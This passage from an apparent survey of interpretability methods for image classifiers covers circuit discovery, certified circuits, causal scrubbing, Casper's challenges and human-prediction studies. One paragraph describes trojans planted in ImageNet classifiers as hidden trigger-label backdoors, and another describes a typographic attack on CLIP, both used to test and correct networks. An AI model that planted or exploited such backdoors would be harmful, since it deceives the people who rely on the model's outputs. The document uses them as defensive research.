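An attack on CLIP provides a better-controlled contrast. If someone writes "zebra" on a photograph of something else, CLIP often outputs "zebra". Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit behind this error by pairing each altered photograph with the original. The two pictures differ only in the text that changes the label, so the pair isolates the cause of the error much better than a contrast with an empty patch of grass isolates the features that identify a zebra.

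They then tried to correct the error. For each part of the circuit, they computed a direction v, the average difference between its activations with and without the text. They removed this direction from the part's output h:

new output = h − α × max(0, c) × v

Here c measures how much of v is present in h, and α sets the strength. The table gives averages over the attack words. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the image with the written word.

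| Placement of the text | Successful attacks, before and after | Accuracy on attacked pictures, before and after | Accuracy on clean pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1%, 2.8% | 34.7%, 50.0% | 57.0%, 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4%, 1.6% | 34.7%, 49.1% | 57.1%, 55.7% |
| Around the border | 39.5%, 3.1% | 34.4%, 45.0% | 57.1%, 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report the results at the correction strength that cuts successful attacks by 90%, so the low success rates are less informative than the other columns. In attacks with one large word, the correction restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack, and accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly. When they applied the same correction to an equal number of connections outside the circuit, attacks became less successful only after the network's general performance had deteriorated badly.

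This is evidence about recognition, because weakening one influence restored the label of the depicted object. In another experiment, on matching pictures to captions with words such as "rifle" inserted, the controls were less clear-cut. Steering along weapon circuits cut the rate of wrongly retrieved captions from 11.68% to about 5%, but steering along random connections cut it to about 9%, so part of the effect did not depend on choosing the right connections.

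### Circuits that survive a change of pictures

Vi-CD returns different circuits for the same class when it is run on different pictures. Żukowska and colleagues ran it 20 times per class, each time on a different set of 128 pictures. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. For runs on the same class, the overlap was between 0.6 and 0.8. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of 200 connections share 150. The other 50 in each might depend more on the pictures than on the network.

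Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy that works with any method of finding circuits. They start from a collection of pictures of one class and delete each picture at random with a fixed probability. They find a circuit from the pictures that are left, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times with new random deletions. The circuits then vote on each component, which in their vision experiments is a channel. With a threshold of 0.95, the votes might come out like this for "zebra":

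| Channel responds to | Circuits that include it, out of 1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 995 | Include |
| Grassland | 600 | Abstain |
| Wheels | 3 | Exclude |

The certified circuit contains only the channels whose decision is "include". Because 1,000 samples give only an estimate of a channel's true share of the votes, the method requires strong statistical evidence that this share exceeds the threshold.

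The votes come with a guarantee. If τ is the threshold and p the probability of deleting a picture, the decisions are stable against any r additions, removals or replacements of pictures, where:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, this gives log(0.55) / log(0.9) = 5.67, so the radius r is 5.

To see why the formula holds, suppose someone replaces five of the pictures. The chance that a random sample omits all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the replacements don't affect such a sample. Only the remaining 41% of samples can produce different circuits. A channel with at least 95% of the votes can therefore lose at most 41 points, which leaves it with a majority of at least 54%. With six replacements, its share could fall to 48%, so the guarantee fails.

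Anani and colleagues guarantee that the decision will not change, but they prove only that a majority of samples would still vote the same way, not that 95% would. On the edited collection, the stripe channel might get 60% of the votes, and the method would then abstain.

The main vision experiments used p = 0.6 instead of 0.9. With 50 pictures per class, p = 0.9 would have left only five on average in each sample. Using p = 0.6 leaves about 20 but lowers the radius to 1. In further tests with 1,000 pictures per class, certified circuits still did better than uncertified ones at a radius of 59.

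The next table shows how often a ResNet-101 predicted the target class when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. The uncertified circuits come from the same search without the voting.

| Test pictures | Whole network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
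| Natural photographs selected to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The "up to 56% higher accuracy" that Anani and colleagues report is a relative gain, from 60% to 94%. The certified circuits were also smaller, using 34% of the channels instead of 70% on ordinary photographs. For a vision transformer, accuracy rose by at most about two percentage points. The first row is weaker evidence than the others because Anani and colleagues tested those circuits on the same photographs they had used to find them.

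A circuit that is right 94% of the time where the whole network is right 7% of the time deserves suspicion. Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes misleading features and keeps a stable core that represents the class. Another explanation is that zeroing most of the channels outside the "crocodile" circuit removes the evidence for other labels, so the network answers "crocodile" almost regardless of the picture. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures labelled with its own class, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

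The last row of the table supports the second. None of those pictures shows an object from the 1,000 classes, so any label the network can give is wrong. A circuit that recognized crocodiles should reject them, yet the certified circuits output the target class for 98% of them. The test Bau and colleagues used for ski resorts, with equal weight on pictures of other classes, would help settle the question.

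The network may use a channel even if the method doesn't certify it as stable. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of those on which the method abstained respond to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues call spurious cues. But abstention means only that the channel's inclusion in the circuit depended on the choice of pictures. If only some of the photographs show a watch on a wrist, the votes for a wrist channel will be split even if the network relies on wrists whenever it detects them. Like the inpainted copies, the voting tends to remove the evidence that an engineer looking for faults would most want to see.

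### Backups and compensation

Circuits may also vary between runs because of how the network works. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation in their runs as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. For example, two attention heads might both pass on the stripe value of 2 to a later layer that uses whichever value is larger, so either head would be enough.

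| Heads that carry the photograph's activations | Stripe value that arrives |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 |
| B only | 2 |
| A only | 2 |
| Neither | 0 |

If Vi-CD tests head A first, it drops A because B still delivers the value, and then it has to keep B. If it tests B first, it drops B and keeps A. Both circuits are sufficient, so neither is the only correct one.

Some of the variation between runs looks like sampling noise rather than redundancy, since the overlap rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 8 to 128. They also found that connections from attention heads varied more than others, but about a third of the connections they counted appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class.

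To distinguish the two explanations, an investigator could take two circuits for "zebra" and, in the intact network, patch the connections found only in the first, then those found only in the second, and then both sets together. Under either explanation, patching one set alone should do little. Patching both should lower the score sharply if the sets are backups for one another, but do little if the differences are noise.

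Compensation is a bigger problem than redundancy, because the remaining parts change what they do when another part is missing. Hu and colleagues describe later attention heads in language models that do this. Arithmetic alone can also have this effect, since many transformers rescale a token's vector to a standard length before the next step. Suppose the standard length is 5 and the vector is (3, 4), which already has that length. Removing the 3 leaves (0, 4), which is rescaled to (0, 5), so the second number grows even though the picture provides no more evidence for it. The experiment then measures the combined effect of losing one part and amplifying the rest.

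Removing parts in groups helps when some parts can back up others. Bau and colleagues removed 20 units together, and their ski resort results show the value of doing so, since removing only the four most important units left accuracy at 64.0%. Group removal doesn't undo the rescaling, but the investigator can do that by holding the later parts at the values they had in the intact run and measuring how much the removed part contributed directly.

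### From a circuit to what it computes

A Vi-CD circuit for "zebra" is a list of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. In ViT-B, each connection carries 768 numbers for every token. The list shows where information about the zebra flows, but not whether it concerns stripes, the mane or the outline of the body. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their circuits with an analysis of individual neurons. Their work on the CLIP attack has the same limitation, because they could suppress the influence of a written word without finding out how the network recognizes it.

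Olah and colleagues give a fuller account of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, each of which responds to a curve at a particular angle. They found that each detector gets most of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive where the line a simpler detector responds to would form part of the larger curve, and negative for curves that bend the opposite way. Later units that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors' output. The researchers also checked how the detectors respond to artificial curves and rotated photographs.

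*Curve Circuits* (2021) uses an algorithm inferred from trained curve detectors to set the weights of an artificial network by hand, without copying the trained weights. Across a range of sizes and angles, the artificial detectors responded much like the originals. A list of important connections wouldn't be enough to build such detectors. The similarity doesn't prove that the account is complete, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

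But detecting curves is part of processing an image, so even an exact account of how a network does it doesn't explain why the network chose one label over another. The work on class circuits does address labels, but it doesn't describe the algorithm those circuits carry out.

To close this gap for the zebra, an investigator would have to replace the circuit with rules she wrote herself, such as "add 1.5 for each unit of stripes and 1 for each unit of mane", and compare the resulting scores with the network's on new photographs of zebras, horses and tigers. Such rules are hard to write when the network's units have several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations, and the investigator can't adjust one without changing the other 24.

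## Testing explanations against known answers and human predictions

Suppose the investigator writes rules for the zebra circuit that reproduce the network's scores on new photographs. She still can't look up whether they are the right rules, because the network's weights came from training and nobody wrote down how it tells zebras from horses. Some researchers therefore build tasks whose answers they already know and see whether other researchers can find them. Others give people an explanation and test whether it helps them predict what the network will do.

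### A secret rule for handwritten digits

Researchers usually choose which network and task to explain, so they may choose easy ones. Stephen Casper of MIT says in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that this is why he posed two challenges in February 2023 in which solvers could not choose the network or task.

For the first challenge, Casper made up a rule that splits the pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about evenly between two labels. He called the labels 1 and 0, but this report calls them "yes" and "no" because they have nothing to do with which digit a picture shows. He trained a small convolutional network on these labels until it got 95.58% of the test pictures right, then published the network and kept the rule secret. Entrants could use any tool, including attribution maps, but to win they had to explain the network's mechanism and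 give sufficient evidence for the explanation. As a hint, he showed them a picture of a handwritten 1.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. The network computes its two scores from a layer of 200 neurons, so they looked at how each neuron affects the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores. They also plotted the layer's activations along the two directions in which they vary most, and the pictures formed a V. The network labeled pictures near the corner "no" and those further out on either arm "yes". Feature visualizations for the neurons behind one arm looked like a 1, and those for the other arm looked like its photographic negative.

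From this they proposed a rule. If x is the picture and t is the handwritten 1 from the hint, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the network computes something like:

s(x) = sum over all pixels i of x(i) × [t(i) − 0.5]

The rule gives the label "yes" if s is very high or very low, and "no" in between. It matched the network's label for 96.2% of the pictures.

Casper's own rule used a distance:

d(x) = sum over all pixels i of |x(i) − t(i)|

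He had labelled pictures "yes" if they were very close to the handwritten 1 or very far from it, and "no" if they were at a medium distance. The two rules look different but are nearly the same. If every pixel of t is either 0 or 1, then |x(i) − t(i)| equals t(i) − 2 × x(i) × [t(i) − 0.5], and adding this up over the picture gives:

d(x) = constant − 2 × s(x)

So the higher s is, the smaller the distance. The match is approximate because the real template has some grey pixels.

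### Interventions and causal scrubbing

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested the mechanism by changing it. They had sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. Setting the detectors to zero gave confusing results. The detectors of the negative push the gap below zero when they detect nothing, so zeroing them moved almost every picture towards "yes". They solved this problem of choosing a neutral value by setting each neuron to its lowest activation on any picture.

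The results matched their prediction. On pictures that resembled the 1, removing the 1-detectors reduced performance to guessing, while removing the other group had almost no effect. On pictures that resembled the negative, the effects were reversed. Every detector raised "yes" and none raised "no", so the network answers "no" when neither group responds, which would have left little for an attribution map for "no" to highlight.

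Their last test was causal scrubbing, which turns a hypothesis into a set of swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Suppose someone claims that our classifier labels a picture "zebra" whenever the stripe value is above 1, and that the grassland unit has no effect. If the claim is right, we can replace the stripe value of 2 with 1.7 from another striped picture, and the grassland value with one from any picture, without changing the label. If the label changes, the claim is incomplete.

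For the digits, they made all the swaps that their hypothesis allowed at once:

| Neurons | Replacement activation |
|---|---|
| The 121 that supposedly do nothing | From any random picture |
| Detectors that should be inactive on this picture | From any other picture on which they should be inactive |
| Detectors that should be active on this picture | From a picture with a similar value of s |

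Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same when the value of s in the last row differed by no more than about 1%. Swapping everything at random would have preserved only about half, because the two labels are about equally common.

A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing while explaining very little. The hypothesis that every activation matters exactly as it is allows no swaps, so scrubbing preserves 100% of the labels. The result for the digits is impressive because that hypothesis allowed so many swaps. But scrubbing tests only which pictures the network treats alike. Any other description that sorted the pictures the same way would get the same result, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could not have used scrubbing to decide whether to describe the network in terms of s or d.

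Casper regrets giving the hint because one person used it to find the rule by experimenting with the network, without studying its mechanism. The answer was correct, so an examiner who asked only for the rule would have had to accept it.

### A network that never learned the rule

The second challenge used a one-layer transformer that took a pair of whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112, and output one of two labels. Casper's rule for the correct label added up several terms, such as 3 if x² was less than 200 × √y, −2 if y² was less than 600 × √x, and the remainder after dividing a power of x by 8. The sign of the total determined the label. The network trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

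Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this calculation in the network. In their account, the network stores two values for each number in each position. It adds the first values for x and y, adds the second values, and chooses one label if both sums exceed their thresholds and the other label otherwise. This simple procedure reproduced 91.5% of the network's labels, and about 94% survived causal scrubbing. The stored values work like a rough map of which pairs get which label. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could recover Casper's rule from the weights, because the network had memorized the training pairs and filled in the gaps between them.

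Casper counted this as a solution, with reservations. It didn't include the rule he had asked for or explain why the network's mistakes lie close to the curved boundaries between the labels. But he accepted the argument that the network hadn't learned that rule, and he took the result as evidence against the hope that networks generally learn neat programs.

Explaining the rule people used to label images is different from explaining how a network assigns those labels. The people who labelled ImageNet's zebras could see the whole animal and knew what a zebra was. A classifier trained on their labels may use stripes, grassland, or a mixture of features that nobody has a word for. An explanation that matched the labellers' reasons perfectly could therefore be wrong about the classifier.

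The difference matters for the digits too. The network's label differs from the one given by Casper's rule on about 4.4% of the test pictures, so someone who stated that rule exactly would still mispredict the network on those pictures. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule fails to match the network's label about as often, and they suspect the network's errors are the reason. A complete account of the network would also have to predict those errors.

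Both of these are toy networks, as Casper himself says. He and his colleagues also tested interpretability tools on full-sized ImageNet classifiers with 12 planted trojans. A trojan is a hidden association, added in training, that makes the network output a chosen label whenever a certain trigger appears in the picture. People looked at the images a tool produced and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding the trigger changes the network's label, so the researchers know what the network uses and not just what the labels mean. But a trigger is an unusually simple cause, and a tool that finds one may still fail to show how the network recognizes an ordinary zebra.

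### Pictures with a built-in answer

Computer-generated pictures allow more systematic tests. *FunnyBirds* (2023) has 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and researchers can produce the same bird with any of these parts missing. If removing the beak lowers the network's score for a species from 8 to 3, and removing the tail lowers it only from 8 to 7, an explanation that ranks the tail above the beak is wrong about that network.

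*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that removing parts in this way has the advantage of taking the answer from the model's own behaviour. The answer can still be incomplete. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the model to assign the label, removing one at a time may change very little, and an examiner would wrongly mark down an explanation that named both.

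Other benchmarks use the task itself to determine what an explanation should highlight. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compares ten kinds of attribution map on a network that answers questions about scenes of simple objects. If the question is what colour the small cube is, the map should highlight the small cube. Some of the paper's conclusions contradict earlier comparisons of the same methods. The test assumes that the network bases its correct answers on the object in question, which is plausible in such simple scenes but isn't guaranteed.

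*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that the outline of a bird in a photograph can't serve as the correct map, because the network may also have used the background. The paper instead uses pictures of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape determines the class, so the map should fall on the shape. This answer is still only roughly right, because a network could tell a triangle from a square by the corners alone, and a map that correctly highlighted three corners would score poorly against the whole triangle.

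An examiner can remove the remaining doubt by writing the classifier by hand, so that every step is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* reviews studies that do this. Those on tabular data replace the trained model with explicit rules, and those on images compute outputs from properties such as the area of a region. But a method that explains hand-written rules correctly may do worse on a trained network, where the same units might represent both stripes and mane.

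Some recent explanations are themselves rules. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), a system called FLUENT explains synthetic pictures of objects with invented names. According to one explanation, the picture contains no Heffix, Krad, Sorbax or Zandool, but does contain an Alorn or a Vornex, and a Frib or a Voop. No attribution map of the picture could highlight the four absent objects. Such a rule is easy to check against the one that generated the labels, but a match wouldn't prove that the network works that way, as the transformer in Casper's second challenge shows.

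### Predicting the label of a new picture

If an explanation tells people how a classifier works, they should be able to predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people and six kinds of attribution map. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the classifier's labels, then guessed its labels for seven new pictures without maps. All but one group also saw a map for each of the first five pictures. For one of these groups, the maps showed what tends to catch the eye in a picture and had nothing to do with the classifier.

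Hiding the maps during the test is important. Otherwise, if a method coloured every wolf red and every husky blue, people could predict every label from the colours without learning anything about the classifier.

The score for a method is:

utility = accuracy of people trained with its maps / accuracy of people trained without maps

Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first had learned from its training pictures to tell huskies from wolves mainly by the background. The second distinguished the leaves of two plant families. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50, and people had to predict whether it would label a picture "kit fox" or "red fox". In the husky and wolf task and the fox task, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so someone who always named the right animal would predict only half of its labels correctly.

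| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted about 82% of the labels, compared with 62% for people who saw no maps. SmoothGrad and occlusion also improved predictions by a statistically significant amount, as did the first three gradient-based methods for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

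Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when people need to know what the classifier detected and not just where. Highlighting the snow behind a wolf shows both, but highlighting the ears of both foxes doesn't show which property of the ears matters. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. They compared only three tasks, which differed in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not yet established.

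They also compared utility with scores on the deletion test. Maps that scored well on deletion were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. The two tests measure different things, since people may learn nothing from a map that picks out the right pixels.

This kind of study comes close to testing an explanation of recognition, because participants have to predict which of two labels the classifier will assign. But they can predict correctly with a wrong rule. If the snowy pictures are also the bright ones, someone who believes that the classifier assigns "wolf" to pictures with bright backgrounds will do as well as someone who believes that it responds to snow. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a stricter version, called counterfactual simulation, in which people see a picture with its label and explanation, then predict what the model will do after someone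 changes the picture. If the changed picture showed a wolf on white sand, the first person would predict "wolf" and the second would not.

### Judging explanations side by side

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Most of the studies used bird species that non-experts can't identify. Besides Grad-CAM and BagNet, they tested two classifiers that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are small patches from training pictures. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, and ProtoTree uses them at each step of a decision tree.

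In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels, which were unnamed, and picked the correct one. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the label they thought the classifier had chosen. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in the first task and 25% in the others.

| Bird pictures | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
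|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct label, classifier right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct label, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | | |
| Picked the classifier's label, classifier right | 69.2% | 50.4% | | |
| Picked the classifier's label, classifier wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | | |

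The second row shows that people tend to believe a prediction when it comes with an explanation, so a reader's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

By design, BagNet chooses the class with the most evidence in its map, so its maps show exactly how the last step works. People who knew to choose the map with the most red should have found the classifier's label almost every time. BagNet's results are therefore more surprising: participants found the label in only 50.4% of cases when the classifier was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the maps for the leading labels looked too much alike. An accurate explanation can evidently fail a test with people. A participant who chose the reddest map would also have passed without learning anything about what makes a bird a grebe.

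*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE treats the prototype methods unfairly. HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one responded, which isn't how many of these classifiers reach a label. It also asks for fine-grained ratings, on which people often disagree. The paper proposes its own test, so its criticism may be biased. But Kim and colleagues did simplify the two methods considerably, because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies. They also found a correlation of only 0.06 between people's ratings of how similar two patches looked and ProtoTree's. People whose similarity ratings differ from the classifier's can't follow its reasoning, even with the full explanation.

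When participants do badly in such studies, the explanations may be wrong, or they may be correct but hard to use. Researchers can distinguish these cases by controlling how correct the explanations are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this with time series plots that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each explanation highlighted part of a plot, and participants predicted the class. Depending on the group, the highlighted part overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that actually determined the class. The same design could be used with images from a collection like FunnyBirds.

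### Predicting what a unit responds to

Experiments with people can also test descriptions of single units. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants what activates a unit in InceptionV1. The participants then saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the unit, each with a different square covered, and were asked which copy activated the unit more. To answer well, they had to know which part of the photograph the unit responds to.

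| What participants saw first | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Synthetic feature visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or combined with synthetic pictures | 66% to 67% |

A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object stayed visible would have been right 63% of the time. So most of the participants' success came from knowing what tends to matter in a photograph, and the visualizations added little. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better.

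Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) set an easier task in a later and larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people pictures that activate a unit most and least, and asked which of two new photographs activates it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time. The newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine.

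However, the 80% accuracy depended on choosing the two new photographs from those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers drew them from slightly less extreme activations, at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance. An engineer examining a photograph of a zebra in fog needs to know how the stripe detector responds to faint stripes, and a description that works only for the most vivid ones doesn't tell her.

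Wrong descriptions can also pass tests that use extreme cases. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show zebras on grassland, "stripes" and "grassland" lead to the same choice. As with the tests of SAE features, a correct choice doesn't show that any of the classifier's labels depends on the unit.

### Replacing the people with a language model

Such studies are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about 25,000 dollars. *ConSim* (2025) therefore uses a language model in place of human participants. The model receives a description of the task, an explanation of the classifier, and some inputs with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new inputs, and the accuracy of these predictions is the explanation's score.

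Having a language model predict a classifier's labels from an explanation tests the explanation only if the model needs it to make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the model can bypass the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of animal photographs correctly. A language model that recognizes the animals itself will predict at least 90% of the classifier's labels, even if the explanation is nonsense. Colin and colleagues guarded against this with human participants by using a set of pictures half of which the classifier had mislabeled. The same precaution would help with language models.

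Another safeguard is to compare predictions of the model's output made before and after seeing the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this for text, with both people and language models as predictors. It treats successful prediction as a special case of faithfulness. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, this is only behavioural faithfulness, because the explanation may still be wrong about the steps between input and output.

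### Models that explain their own labels

Multimodal language models can label a picture and generate an explanation for the label. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on pictures of flowers, pets, everyday objects and textures. In each trial, the model received one or five labelled examples of two to four classes and had to label a new picture. The experiment varied what the model had to write along with the label. The strictest format used description logic, a formal language for defining classes.

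A second language model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The quality closest to the criterion of contrast is "local discriminativeness", which is whether the explanation names features that distinguish the predicted class from the others.

| What the model wrote besides the label | Labels correct | Local discriminativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.8% | |
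| A short explanation | 93.6% | 3.69 |
| A list of visible features | 93.1% | 3.62 |
| Features and if-then rules | 92.3% | 3.91 |
| Definitions in description logic | 90.1% | 3.10 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that having to explain makes the models less accurate, but most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, whose accuracy fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average accuracy of the other three models fell by less than one percentage point. Asking for a short explanation in ordinary language barely reduced accuracy.

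They also found that correct labels tended to come with explanations that scored higher on local discriminativeness. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.35 in every format except description logic, where it was 0.21. They take this to mean that when a model has found the distinguishing evidence, it can also describe it.

The correlation could have a simpler cause. The judge sees the picture, the possible labels and the label the model chose. If a model calls a zebra a horse, its explanation will either be untrue of the picture or fail to favour "horse". The judge would give that explanation a low score regardless of how the model arrived at the label, so the correlation would appear even if every explanation were an after-the-fact justification.

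Three researchers checked the judge by grading 192 of the trials themselves. Their scores for local discriminativeness correlated with the judge's at 0.66, which suggests that the judge grades explanations much as people do. But neither the researchers nor the judge looked at the model's activations or changed the picture, so neither could check what caused the label. A high score means roughly that the explanation meets the two conditions that Hendricks and colleagues set for their sentences about birds. Like those sentences, it can cite a feature the model didn't use, for example by naming the stripes when the model relied on the grassland.

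Sometimes the explanations don't even describe the image correctly. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues mention a model that named the right species of flower but gave the wrong number of petals. If the number of petals had determined the label, the model should have named a different species, so it probably relied on something else.

To find out whether stripes caused the label "zebra", an investigator could paint over them in the image and run the model again. If the label changes to "horse" and the new explanation doesn't mention stripes, the original explanation has passed a test it could have failed. If the label is still "zebra", the stripes were not necessary, even if the original explanation cited them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports earlier work of this kind on text, in which language models gave inconsistent explanations after the input was changed.
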